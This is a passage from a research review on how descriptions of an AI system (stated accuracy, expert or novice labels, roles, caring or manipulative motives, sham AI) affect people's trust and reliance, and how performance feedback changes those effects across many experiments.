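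The reminders also make it harder to judge how long the effect would last in ordinary use. Someone who reads a developer's claim once, before installing a product, may forget it within days. A product that displays its accuracy next to every answer is closer to these experiments. The first study also kept the stated figure on the screen but showed the observed accuracy only once. Rechkemmer and Yin repeated both figures throughout the second half. Observed accuracy then had a much larger effect on switching than stated accuracy did (0.75 standard deviations against 0.19), although the two observed accuracies were also further apart than the two stated ones.

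Researchers could settle the question by removing the stated figure after the feedback screen for a random half of the participants. If people in that half who had read "90%" still relied on the model more than those who had read "60%", their memory of the figure would still be affecting them. That would not show a bias, because it is reasonable to remember a true test result and give it some weight. Yin and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which people reject an accurate model because it happens to do badly on the first few cases they see.

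The feedback also differed from ordinary experience because participants read a single percentage instead of seeing the model succeed or fail on particular cases. The "observed accuracy" was therefore a second stated figure, though it described predictions they had just worked through. A single summary allows only one measurement before the evidence and one after it. Two measurements cannot show whether the gap was shrinking steadily, levelling off or about to disappear, so they cannot distinguish most of the theories of updating. Participants also had no individual results to misread, so confirmatory bias could not arise.

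### Accuracy figures without feedback

A framing effect can last only if it exists at first, and stating a middling accuracy figure may not produce one. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people approved or rejected ten loan applications with advice from an AI system. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the same figure with a comparison, such as the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast. Everyone made a decision before seeing the advice and a final one afterwards.

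Neither the figure nor the comparison significantly changed agreement or switching. People who read the figure alone made correct decisions 55% of the time, about the same as the 54% in the group without it. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so both groups would have done better by following it every time.

This result is consistent with the speed-dating experiments, where figures of 60% and 70% also had about the same effect as no figure. The loan experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. He and colleagues chose a sample large enough to reliably detect an effect of f = 0.25, which is as large as the effect on switching in the first speed-dating experiment, where some people read 90% or 95%. Because participants got no performance feedback, the loan experiment cannot show whether feedback removes a framing effect. In the earlier work, nearly half of the effect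 of stated accuracy on switching remained after people observed 80% accuracy, so He and colleagues overstate the result when they write that observed accuracy "canceled out" the effect.

He and colleagues suspect that their participants overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, 20 people without AI advice got only 43% of the loan decisions right. If overconfidence kept people from using the system, showing them their own scores might have increased reliance more than any description of the system. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which gave participants a similar accuracy figure, also found that people did much worse than the AI. Participants had read that the AI was about 76% accurate, but they got only 49.8% of answers right after seeing its predictions.

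### Newer experiments

There seem to be no direct replications of the speed-dating experiments with language models, though newer studies cover parts of the design. Jones and colleagues varied a chatbot's real accuracy and the feedback people received, but not what people read about its accuracy beforehand. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports experiments in which people tried to detect lies with help from AI advisers of low, medium or high accuracy. People who received no accuracy figure overestimated the accuracy of the two weaker advisers and were about right about the best one. The more accurate they expected an adviser to be, the more often they switched to its guess. If people who see no figure expect more from AI now than they did in 2019, a low stated figure might therefore reduce reliance on AI today, even though it made no difference then.

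Two other studies concern the mismatch between what people expect and what they get. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people assess six job applicants with the help of algorithmic scores, three of which were 40% too low. The wrong scores lowered trust, and in a statistical analysis, participants' sense that the system had violated their expectations accounted for the whole drop. This supports the idea that an introduction affects trust by setting the standard for later performance, but Hunsicker and colleagues did not vary the introduction.

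Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, gave people image classifiers that differed in confidence and accuracy. In most cases, people trusted a classifier less if it showed high confidence but had low accuracy. An exaggerated claim may thus reduce trust in a system once people can see its performance, which the speed-dating experiments did not clearly show. However, a confidence score comes with each answer, so users can repeatedly compare it with the result, while a claim in an introduction comes before there are any results.

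*Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (2026) is an experiment now under way. According to its registry entry, participants estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI system's estimate and then revise their own. The researchers randomly vary what participants read about the system's accuracy while keeping the expected accuracy the same, and one group reads nothing about it. They plan to finish at the end of December 2026.

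## Single-session experiments on role labels, expertise claims and humanlike descriptions

Unlike an accuracy figure, the word "expert" does not specify how many mistakes to expect from a system, so two people who hear the same label may expect different things. Descriptions of an AI as caring or as having a mind are even vaguer. Experiments on such descriptions also differ widely in how much performance people see, from hundreds of answers with feedback on each to a single chat with no feedback.

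### Expert and novice labels

*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes a simulated luggage-screening experiment that Madhavan and Wiegmann published in 2007. Participants checked 200 bags for contraband with the help of an adviser. Some read that the adviser was human and others that it was a machine, and the description presented it as either an expert or a novice. Its advice was right 70% of the time for some participants and 90% for others.

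Overall, participants trusted the automated adviser more when it was labelled an "expert" than when it was labelled a "novice". But when its advice was right only 70% of the time, they followed the "expert" more often at first and the "novice" more often by the end. They also thought the "novice" was more reliable. When the advice was right 90% of the time, participants thought the "expert" was more reliable.

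The result at 90% resembles the speed-dating experiments, in which a flattering accuracy figure kept most of its effect on reliance only if the model did well. At 70% the effect reversed, whereas neither speed-dating study found a clear reversal. The reversal also extended to estimates of reliability, which is surprising because a contrast effect should change ratings but not those estimates. Spain's explanation is that people expect automation, especially "expert" automation, to be perfect, so they notice its errors and underestimate how often it is right.

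On this account, people forgive a novice's errors more readily than an expert's. But Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, found that the penalty depended on whether the adviser was a machine. When "expert" automation made errors, people depended on it less than on "expert" humans. With "novices", they depended more on the machine than on the human. Yet people always gave automation higher scores than humans on the trust questionnaire, so the penalty appeared in their behaviour but not in their reported trust.

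*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a later paper by Madhavan, attributes to the 2007 work a finding that seems to contradict Spain's account. People with a "novice" aid were probably more sensitive to its easy errors, such as missing a target they had easily spotted themselves. Both claims could be true if a modest label makes people lenient about hard cases but quick to dismiss a system that fails an easy one.

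Spain also describes an experiment by Mayer (2008), in which written descriptions led people to expect high, standard or low performance from automation in a simulated warehouse. People who expected high performance depended on the automation more, but only during the first session. By the end, the groups depended on it equally.

### An expertise label that lasted an hour

Spain's own experiment had a different outcome. Students saw a radar image for one second and decided whether it contained an enemy target. Forty of them read that their aid, Super Contrast Detector, came from a top military research firm and was already used by the US military in the Middle East. Another 40 read that their aid, Contrast Detector, came from a small technical college and had "relatively ineffective" algorithms. Both aids gave the same advice. Each student judged 192 images in about an hour, 144 of them with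 advice, and learned after every image whether their own decision had been correct.

Spain measured trust before the task, after each piece of advice and at the end of each half, so this is one of the few experiments on labels where we can see how much of the initial difference remained. Before the first image, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.82 for the "expert" aid and 3.64 for the "novice" aid. In the questionnaires during and after the task, it averaged 3.31 for the "expert" and 2.84 for the "novice". The gap shrank from 1.18 points to 0.47, leaving about 40% of it, or 45% when measured by Cohen's f. These shares are close to those in the first speed-dating experiment, where people had seen a summary of just 20 predictions.

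Under the Bayesian formula, keeping that much of the gap after so many images would mean that people gave the description the weight of roughly 70 to 85 answers, several times the weight given to the stated accuracy in the speed-dating experiment. But trust scores are not estimates of accuracy, and people probably learned less from each image than they would have from a plainly right or wrong answer. The aid always displayed a message that a target could be present, with a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%, and targets were present at those rates, so the aid had hardly made a mistake if it gave 25% confidence and there was no target. Spain suggests that people judged this graded advice less severely than a simple "present" or "absent", which may be why trust in the "expert" did not collapse as it had in the luggage experiment.

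The label also affected behaviour. Students with the "expert" aid reported a target on 58% of the images with advice, compared with 52% for the "novice" aid. They raised more false alarms as a result, and their overall scores were no better. Spain had expected trust in the "expert" to fall faster as its errors accumulated, but the ratings after each piece of advice did not clearly show this. The label's effect on behaviour did change over time, and the change depended on image quality. Spain does not break this interaction down, so the effect could have declined on one kind of image without this showing in the average.

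Two features of the task may have helped the label's effect persist. The aid's name appeared on the screen with its advice, so students did not have to remember that they were using a "super" detector. The task was also so hard that students performed at about chance level on the blurrier half of the images, which gave them little basis for overruling the aid.

Spain and Bliss ran a smaller version of the experiment with 41 students, reported in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*. The label affected behaviour when the images were poor but made no significant difference when they were clearer. When the aid gave 50% confidence on a poor image, students whose aid was labelled "expert" reported a target in 15.7 out of 24 cases on average, compared with 12.8 for those whose aid was labelled "novice". Feedback followed every decision in both conditions,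 so the number of answers students had checked cannot explain the contrast. They seem to have relied on the label when they could not judge the image themselves.

### Comparing a description with no description, or with a human adviser

Even an unflattering description may increase trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had 40 students search 400 X-ray images of luggage for knives, with feedback after each image. Half read about the functions of their automated aid, and that it was new and had not yet established its credibility. The others learned only that they would have an aid. The aid was right 70% of the time in one block of 200 images and 90% in the other.

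Students who had read the description trusted the aid more (an average score of 6.90 against 5.59). When the aid was right 70% of the time, they also followed its all-clear messages more often (74% against 63%). At 90% accuracy this difference disappeared. The speed-dating experiments showed the opposite pattern, so their results may not hold for every kind of introduction.

However, the two groups differed in how much they knew about the aid as well as in how favourably they had heard it described, and knowing what a system does may help people use it. Madhavan measured trust only after each block, so it is unclear whether the 1.31-point gap shrank or grew during use.

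In *Who's the real expert here?*, Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019) gave people a human and an automated adviser with different credentials to help them choose a military convoy's route through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents. People generally trusted the human more, and preferred the machine only when its credentials were far better. In 2005, Madhavan had found higher trust in automation. The difference may come from the task, or from seeing both advisers side by side. The preferences in the 2019 study indicate how strong a label must be to outweigh whether the adviser is human or a machine, but not how the label's influence changes once people have seen routes succeed or fail.

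### Technical facts about a model

Modern descriptions of AI systems more often mention the developer and training data than call the system an expert. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such details on 42 students from computer science courses. Each student did a practice job interview over video. Two to twelve days later, they read about the AI that had supposedly analysed it, then reviewed ratings of 12 of their answers for conciseness and anxiety, which trained human coders had actually produced.

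One group read that a graduate student had built the model using a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, and 150 interview transcripts. The other read that it was a deep neural network from Meta, trained on 63 million news articles and then on interviews. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing, so inattention cannot have weakened the effect much.

Students who had read the advanced description gave themselves ratings closer to the AI's. They had rated six of the answers before they knew anything about the model, so Chu and colleagues could check whether they changed their minds. They moved towards the AI's ratings more than the other group did, and were also more willing to use its suggestions in future interviews.

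Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference was in the same direction, with an effect size of about 0.17 compared with 0.42 for agreement, but a sample of 42 could easily miss an effect that small.

The students never learned whether the AI's ratings were right. They could compare the ratings with their own impressions, but how anxious a person sounds is partly a matter of opinion. The experiment shows that a technical description can influence people across a dozen outputs, but it didn't test whether that influence would survive performance feedback.

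### A role whose effect reversed after use

In their experiments, Khadpe and colleagues measured participants' expectations immediately before use and their opinions immediately after. Participants planned a holiday by chatting with what they thought was an AI travel agent. They asked about hotels and flights to three cities, compared the options and booked a package. The replies were written by five trained customer-service workers, who drew on a fixed database, kept an emotionally neutral tone and did not know what each participant had read.

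Four groups each read a single sentence introducing the bot as modelled after a different character. A "trained professional travel assistant" implied competence and warmth, a "shrewd travel executive" competence without warmth, a "toddler" warmth without competence, and an "inexperienced teenager" neither. A fifth group read no such sentence. The main experiment had 140 participants after exclusions.

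| What the role implied | Rating, from 1 to 5 | Low | High | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 | +0.69 |
| Competence | Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 | −0.44 |
| Competence | Willingness to keep using it, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 | −0.83 |
| Competence | Willingness to cooperate with it, after use | 4.39 | 3.69 | −0.70 |
| Warmth | Warmth expected before use | 2.71 | 3.53 | +0.82 |
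| Warmth | Warmth after use | 3.50 | 3.64 | +0.14 |
| Warmth | Willingness to cooperate with it, after use | 3.85 | 4.23 | +0.38 |

The one-sentence descriptions of competence roles still influenced ratings after the whole conversation, but the effect had reversed. The usability gap went from 0.79 standard deviations in favour of the competent roles to 0.48 against them.

On average, both groups found the agent more usable than they had expected, so disappointment doesn't explain this result. People who had read a high-competence role were less surprised. Their ratings rose by 0.48 points, compared with 1.61 in the low-competence group. The averages fit the earlier formula for a contrast effect if people added 64% of their surprise, instead of half, to the quality they observed.

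High-competence roles nonetheless attract more interest from potential users. When Khadpe and colleagues showed the descriptions to 80 other people who never used the agent, interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the high-competence roles and 1.50 for the low-competence ones. A company that described its travel agent as a toddler might therefore please its customers but attract very few of them. This comparison is looser than the one for usability because different people answered different questions before and after use, whereas the same people gave both usability ratings.

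The reversal may also depend on an extremely modest introduction. Khadpe and colleagues ran another experiment with five warm roles of increasing competence. Willingness to keep using the agent averaged 4.42 when it was described as a "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". The only statistically significant differences were from "toddler". Moderately modest descriptions may therefore do little to increase people's willingness to keep using an agent.

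Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people forgive mistakes less when they expect competence. The experiments did not test this directly because they never varied the agent's mistakes. But among the 80 people who only read a description, those told the agent had a high-competence role said they were more willing to cooperate with it and tolerate its errors (2.80 against 1.58). They may have overestimated their patience, since nothing had gone wrong yet.

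After the conversation, people who had read a warm role no longer saw the agent as significantly warmer than the others did, which is reasonable given that its replies were equally neutral. But they were more willing to cooperate with it. They also typed more during the conversation, an average of 101 words against 82, and spent about four minutes longer on it. The warm role had no significant effect on their willingness to keep using the agent.

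Each participant had only one conversation, lasting no more than 20 minutes. A second could have shown whether the reversal persisted or whether people had started to judge the agent by their own experience in the first.

### Introductory information before an emergency

For an automated car, reliance at one particular moment can matter more than average trust. In a 2018 experiment, researchers gave 40 people introductory information that either promoted or lowered their trust in a car that could drive itself but might need them to take over. Everyone then took the same simulated 17-minute motorway drive, which included three events, with another task to do in between. Taking over was optional in the first and last events, but in the second they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

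Drivers given the trust-promoting information looked less at the road and instruments and more at their other task. In the emergency, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group, and six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If each group had 20 drivers, a difference this large in collisions would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

The emergency also gave drivers strong evidence of the car's limits, yet the groups still differed in the last situation, which came after it. The odds of overruling the automation differed between the groups by a factor of 3.65 before the emergency and by a factor of 5 afterward. With so few drivers, the increase could easily be due to chance, but the effect had not obviously faded.

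According to the researchers' summary, drivers given the trust-promoting information were more likely to overrule the car, although they watched the road less and reacted later. One would expect the opposite, and the summary may have the comparison reversed. If it is right, greater trust went along with more intervention in harmless situations and slower intervention in the dangerous one. Either way, the groups still differed after the emergency, at least for the few minutes that remained.

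The car behaved identically in both groups' emergencies, but six drivers in one group experienced a crash and the rest avoided one. An introduction that changes how people use a system can also change the evidence they get about it. To learn how a framing effect responds to the same evidence, researchers would have to compare drivers whose emergencies ended the same way, or show everyone the same recording of an emergency.

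### Caring and manipulative motives

Conversation gives users even more influence over the evidence they see. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had participants read that a chatbot offering mental health advice had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Participants then talked to the chatbot and rated it. For 160 of them, it ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Another 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that produces replies by applying fixed rules to the user's words.

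| Chatbot | Rating after use, from 1 to 7 | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3 | Empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3 | Effective at giving mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA | Trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA | Empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| ELIZA | Effective at giving mental health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

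The stated motive still affected all three ratings after the conversation with GPT-3, but it had no significant effect on any of them with ELIZA. People strongly agreed that ELIZA often said things that made no sense, and perhaps no introduction could have made up for that. The speed-dating experiments showed a similar loss of effect after poor performance. But most of ELIZA's ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for the groups to differ. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked for these ratings only once, so it is unclear how large the effects were before the conversation.

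The stated motive affected how trustworthy participants found the GPT-3 chatbot, but did not significantly affect whether they found it generally helpful. This fits the earlier suggestion that claims about motives have longer-lasting effects than claims about competence, because using an AI tests claims about motives less.

### Conversation that reinforces a primed belief

The tone of a user's messages also affects how a language-model chatbot replies. Suppose a user has read that a chatbot is manipulative and opens with a suspicious question. The reply may sound defensive, which seems to confirm the suspicion, and the user's next question is sharper. The user then has real evidence for the belief, but partly produced it. Another user who expects kindness and writes warmly may get warm replies from the same model.

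To look for such a spiral, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used two programs to score how positive or negative each message was. After the conversation, they asked participants what motive they thought the chatbot had and grouped them by their answers. Among those who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive according to one of the programs, while the users' messages showed no clear trend. ELIZA's messages showed no significant trend in any group.

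This is consistent with a spiral, but does not establish that the introduction started one. The analysis groups participants by the motive they believed the chatbot had, which was not always the one they had been assigned to read about. Someone whose conversation went badly for an unrelated reason might have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative. The trends were also weak. Even among participants who saw manipulation, a message's position in the conversation accounted for only about 1% to 3% of the variation in its tone. Comparing the trends between the assigned groups would be a better test, because participants were assigned at random.

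If the spiral is real, a framing effect could persist without any bias in how people learn. Ines and Paul saw the same ten tax answers, but two people in separate conversations with the same chatbot see different replies, and each may be right about the replies they got. The travel-agent experiments largely prevented this by using neutral operators, and their conversations showed no significant differences in the kinds of words people used. The spiral would have much more time to develop with a relationship-seeking chatbot that people use for weeks.

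### Humanlike explanations and minds

An AI can also seem humanlike because of how it explains its advice. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, asked people to estimate the prison sentence in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. The model's accuracy was either high or low, and its explanations were either humanlike or not. People trusted the accurate model more, and their self-reported trust in it grew over the 20 cases. Humanlike explanations had no general effect on trust, but they increased trust in the accurate model.

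A humanlike style therefore increased trust further when performance was good but did not make up for poor performance. The explanations differed somewhat from an introduction because they accompanied the advice throughout the task. Any effect late in the task could come from the explanation on the screen at the time instead of a lasting first impression.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, varied how they introduced an AI companion to 46 people recruited at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Most of them used language models every week but not companion apps. Half read that the companion, Jackie, would "thoughtfully respond" on the basis of its "deep mind and emotion". The other half read that it would generate responses from a database, without any mind or emotion. Everyone then talked for 15 minutes to the same character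 on Replika, a commercial companion app, and rated how suitable it was as a companion.

People who had read about a mind reported feeling more in tune with Jackie and more connected to it. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of whether it could inspire or fulfil them. Ratings were low overall, and Banks and Li interpret the effect as reduced scepticism. They did not measure trust. They also asked about companionship only after the chat, so the result cannot show whether the conversation had weakened the description's effect.

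The description only modestly influenced what people believed. After the chat, 12 of the 23 people who had read that Jackie had a mind chose a description of it that included warmth and empathy, compared with 6 of the 23 who had read that it didn't have one. This difference could be due to chance. Banks and Li also compared people's beliefs about AI minds before the experiment with their beliefs about Jackie afterwards. The two groups' beliefs had diverged slightly, but again not significantly.

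Participants could not have determined in those 15 minutes whether the description was true. Some tried by asking Jackie whether it had a mind or was alive, but its answers were poor evidence either way because the app was designed for companionship. A user who found them convincing would have had no correct answer to compare them with.

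## Experiments in which feedback is missing, delayed or uninformative

People who cannot tell whether a system was right learn little about its accuracy, even from repeated use. Their opinion of it may still change, because they can use other clues, such as how often it agrees with them. Most experiments on this point varied either the feedback or the description of the system, but not both, so applying their results to framing effects requires some inference.

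### Conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback using language models that argued for an answer in conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows the share of participants who switched to its answer in the fifth conversation.

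| Experiment | Confidence in own answer | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | High | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | High | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the assistants' success at persuading them diverged as the feedback came in. When the always-right assistant disagreed with a student, its success rate rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. The always-wrong assistant's rate fell from 56% to 35%, then recovered to 61% in the last conversation, probably because the student felt very unsure about that question. If we assume that a person with no confidence is equally likely to pick either answer, students that unsure would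 switch about 40% of the time by chance. The always-wrong assistant persuaded them significantly more often than that.

Following it could have been reasonable. Someone with Ines's prior, which was worth 20 answers and centred on 90%, would still expect an assistant to be right 75% of the time after four straight errors, which is better than guessing if she has no idea of the answer. Someone with Paul's prior would expect 50% and have no reason to follow it. An introduction could therefore determine whether people keep using a failing assistant after so short a record, even when they get feedback on every answer.

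The second experiment gave no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and ended with a question that each student had answered correctly and with confidence. The record again made a difference only for students who saw the answers. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant's lead of 48% to 38% could easily be due to chance.

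Students without feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when students disagreed with the assistant, the always-right one persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. Afterwards, students also estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet neither resisting particular false claims nor thinking less of the assistant made students less likely to follow it on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

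This study varied the assistant's performance but not its framing. All participants read the same neutral description of an "advisor", with a warning that it might not always be correct, so any conclusion about framing is an inference. If people rely on the assistant equally after four right answers and after four wrong ones, then using it without feedback is unlikely to reduce a difference in reliance between two groups who read different descriptions of it. The descriptions could still lose their effect in other ways, such as through forgetting, but five short conversations in one sitting provide little evidence about that.

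Reliance was also high from the start. In a fourth experiment, when GPT-5 disagreed with people in their first conversation, before it had any track record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. A flattering introduction could raise reliance only a little from that level, but an unflattering one could lower it more, and people without feedback might then have no reason to revise their low opinion.

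### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

When people cannot check a system's answers, they can compare them with their own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) examined this with the same kind of speed-dating predictions as the earlier experiments on stated accuracy. They asked 315 people to make such predictions and rate their confidence, then picked 20 cases on which most people confidently gave the same answer, which was sometimes wrong. New participants worked through these cases with a model that gave the majority answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. They received no information about its performance. Lu and Yin used ten further cases to measure how far participants followed the model.

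Lu and Yin found that people relied more on models that had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, they told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. From then on, participants' reliance depended mostly on the stated accuracy and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them.

A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. Confident disagreement lowered reliance if people had agreed with the model mostly on cases they felt sure about, but made no difference if they had agreed mostly on cases they felt unsure about.

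If people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, a framing effect can fade without any feedback. Suppose Ines and Paul ask the assistant only yes-or-no questions and answer each one themselves first. The assistant is right 80% of the time, they are right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. Each of them will then agree with it on 59% of the questions:

0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59

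If Ines and Paul count every agreement with the assistant as a correct answer, the gap between their estimates halves after 20 questions, as it would with real feedback. But both estimates move towards 59%, so they end up agreeing with each other and underrating the assistant. If the assistant shared all their misconceptions, they would always agree with it and come to think it nearly infallible. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

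Only users with an opinion of their own can use this substitute. The experiments by Jones and colleagues were designed to make it useless. Their assistant agreed with each student in exactly two of the first four conversations, whatever its accuracy, and the students had been right about half of the questions. That may be why four wrong answers reduced trust in the assistant so little. Outside the laboratory, an assistant that was always wrong would often contradict users who knew the subject, and might lose their trust without any formal feedback.

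Research on advice from other people suggests the same. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports an experiment that varied an adviser's accuracy separately from how often the adviser agreed with the participant. Without feedback, participants' stated trust depended on agreement and not on accuracy, although both affected how much the advice changed their confidence. Agreement still mattered when participants got feedback on every answer.

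### Sham AI

Sham AI is a system that researchers describe to participants as AI support, although it gives none. The method comes from medicine, where patients who take a placebo, such as a sugar pill, can feel better because they expect to. Since a sham system gives no support, any difference it makes must come from what people believe about it.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people unscramble letters to form words. In one of their two experiments, they analysed data from 75 people who each worked through 40 puzzles without support and 40 with an AI that supposedly read their stress from a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. Nothing adjusted the difficulty in either set. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 in each case, so their forecast for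 the AI was accurate, but they had underestimated how well they would do alone.

Afterwards, people still rated their performance higher with the AI than without it. Their ratings had fallen by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but by about the same amount with and without the AI, and the gap between the two had not narrowed significantly. The description therefore changed expected and rated performance, but not measured performance. Kosch and colleagues did not measure trust itself.

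These results could suggest anchoring, but the participants had little evidence against what they believed. They expected the AI to help them solve only about three more puzzles. Someone who solves 61% of the puzzles will, by chance alone, have scores that differ by four or more between two sets of 40 about two times in five. Even a participant who kept an exact count could not have ruled out the expected benefit.

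The other experiment seems to offer a better test. Its analysis covered 255 people, some of whom read that the puzzles would get easier after an error and harder after a correct answer. This group could have checked the claim during the task, but they still rated their performance higher than people who expected no support, both before and after the task. Kosch and colleagues see this as a sign that people overlook evidence against a system they believe in.

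A simpler explanation is that the puzzles often did get easier after an error. The words had three to eight letters and appeared in random order. People make more mistakes on long words, and the word after a long one is usually shorter. Much of what participants saw would therefore have matched the description even if they were paying close attention.

A better test for an anchor would be to show each person their two scores after the task and then ask for the ratings again. If people who had solved 24 puzzles with the AI and 24 without it still said they had done better with it, a lack of evidence could not explain their belief.

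Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether a discouraging description could lower expectations. Laboratory participants had to identify letters flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Half read that an AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The others read that it had done the opposite and was "unreliable" and "risky". Everyone then did 200 trials with the AI supposedly switched on and 200 with it switched off, although no AI existed.

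Across both groups, the 64 people in the analysis estimated that they would get, or had got, about 142 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off. The description had no detectable effect on these estimates. People performed slightly better when they thought the AI was on, answering correctly 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4% and responding 7 milliseconds faster.

The participants could hardly have noticed a gain of one or two letters, because they had a poor idea of their own scores. They received feedback during 50 practice trials but not in the main task. Afterwards, they guessed on average that they had got about 130 out of 200 right, when the true figure was around 180. Use did weaken one expectation, however. Their rating of the AI's effect on speed, on a scale where 50 meant no difference, fell from 62 before the task to 55 after it.

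Some people may not have taken in the negative description. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues showed it to 90 people and asked how they expected to do on the task, which they never performed. One group could continue regardless of their answers to a comprehension check, and expected about 20 more correct responses with the AI on. The other group had to answer every question correctly before continuing. They expected no clear difference in correct responses, but still expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI.

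High expectations of AI in general persisted despite a single negative paragraph. In the laboratory, the two descriptions produced no clear initial difference in expectations, so this result does not show that a framing effect survives feedback. It also does not show that people would remain optimistic after watching an AI fail. Only 27 of the 64 laboratory participants later said they had fully believed an AI was adjusting the task.

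### Explanations instead of outcomes

Developers often offer explanations to help users judge a system whose answers they cannot check, but an explanation does not reveal whether an answer was right. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) compared explanations with outcome feedback in experiments with 800 and 711 people, who estimated the chance that couples from real speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants made their own estimate, saw an AI's, and could then revise theirs. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned what the couple had decided after submitting each revised estimate.

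The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's. A person who starts at 40%, sees the AI say 80% and settles on 60% has moved half the way. Learning the outcomes increased this movement by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The effect of explanations was at most half as large and was not reliably different from zero. Neither outcomes nor explanations improved the accuracy of people's final estimates much.

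Feedback increased reliance in Ahn and colleagues' study, but in the conversations with language models, it mainly reduced reliance on assistants that made mistakes. The difference makes sense because this AI was more accurate than people on average, and Jones and colleagues' participants had trusted their assistant from the start. Ahn and colleagues did not vary how they introduced the AI, so their results cannot show whether seeing outcomes would have narrowed a framing effect more than explanations would.

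Even prompt feedback can be weak evidence. If the AI gives a couple a 70% chance of a second date and they decide against one, the AI has not necessarily made a mistake, since a perfect forecaster would see that happen three times in ten. People can learn much less about an AI's quality from ten such outcomes, the number that counted in these experiments, than from ten tax answers that are plainly right or wrong. People may have relied on the AI more partly because they saw their own estimates fail, as Yin and colleagues suggested of their participants.

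### Feedback that arrives a day later

In much professional work, people learn the results only after they finish the job. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, in which 53 volunteers searched images for soldiers. They completed five sessions of 30 images, with two days between sessions. For each image, participants decided whether a soldier was present, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust in the AI before the first image and after every ten.

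Participants received feedback the day after each session. One group received their own score and the AI's. A second received the correct answers for six of the images, with the AI's explanations. A third learned only how their score ranked against other participants' scores.

Fer and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the trust ratings. The best version of their main model explained about 70% of the variation. Initial trust, which participants had reported before seeing any recommendations, was the most useful predictor. Removing it lowered the explained variation by 18 percentage points, compared with only two for removing the type of feedback, although other variables in the model also carried information about the feedback.

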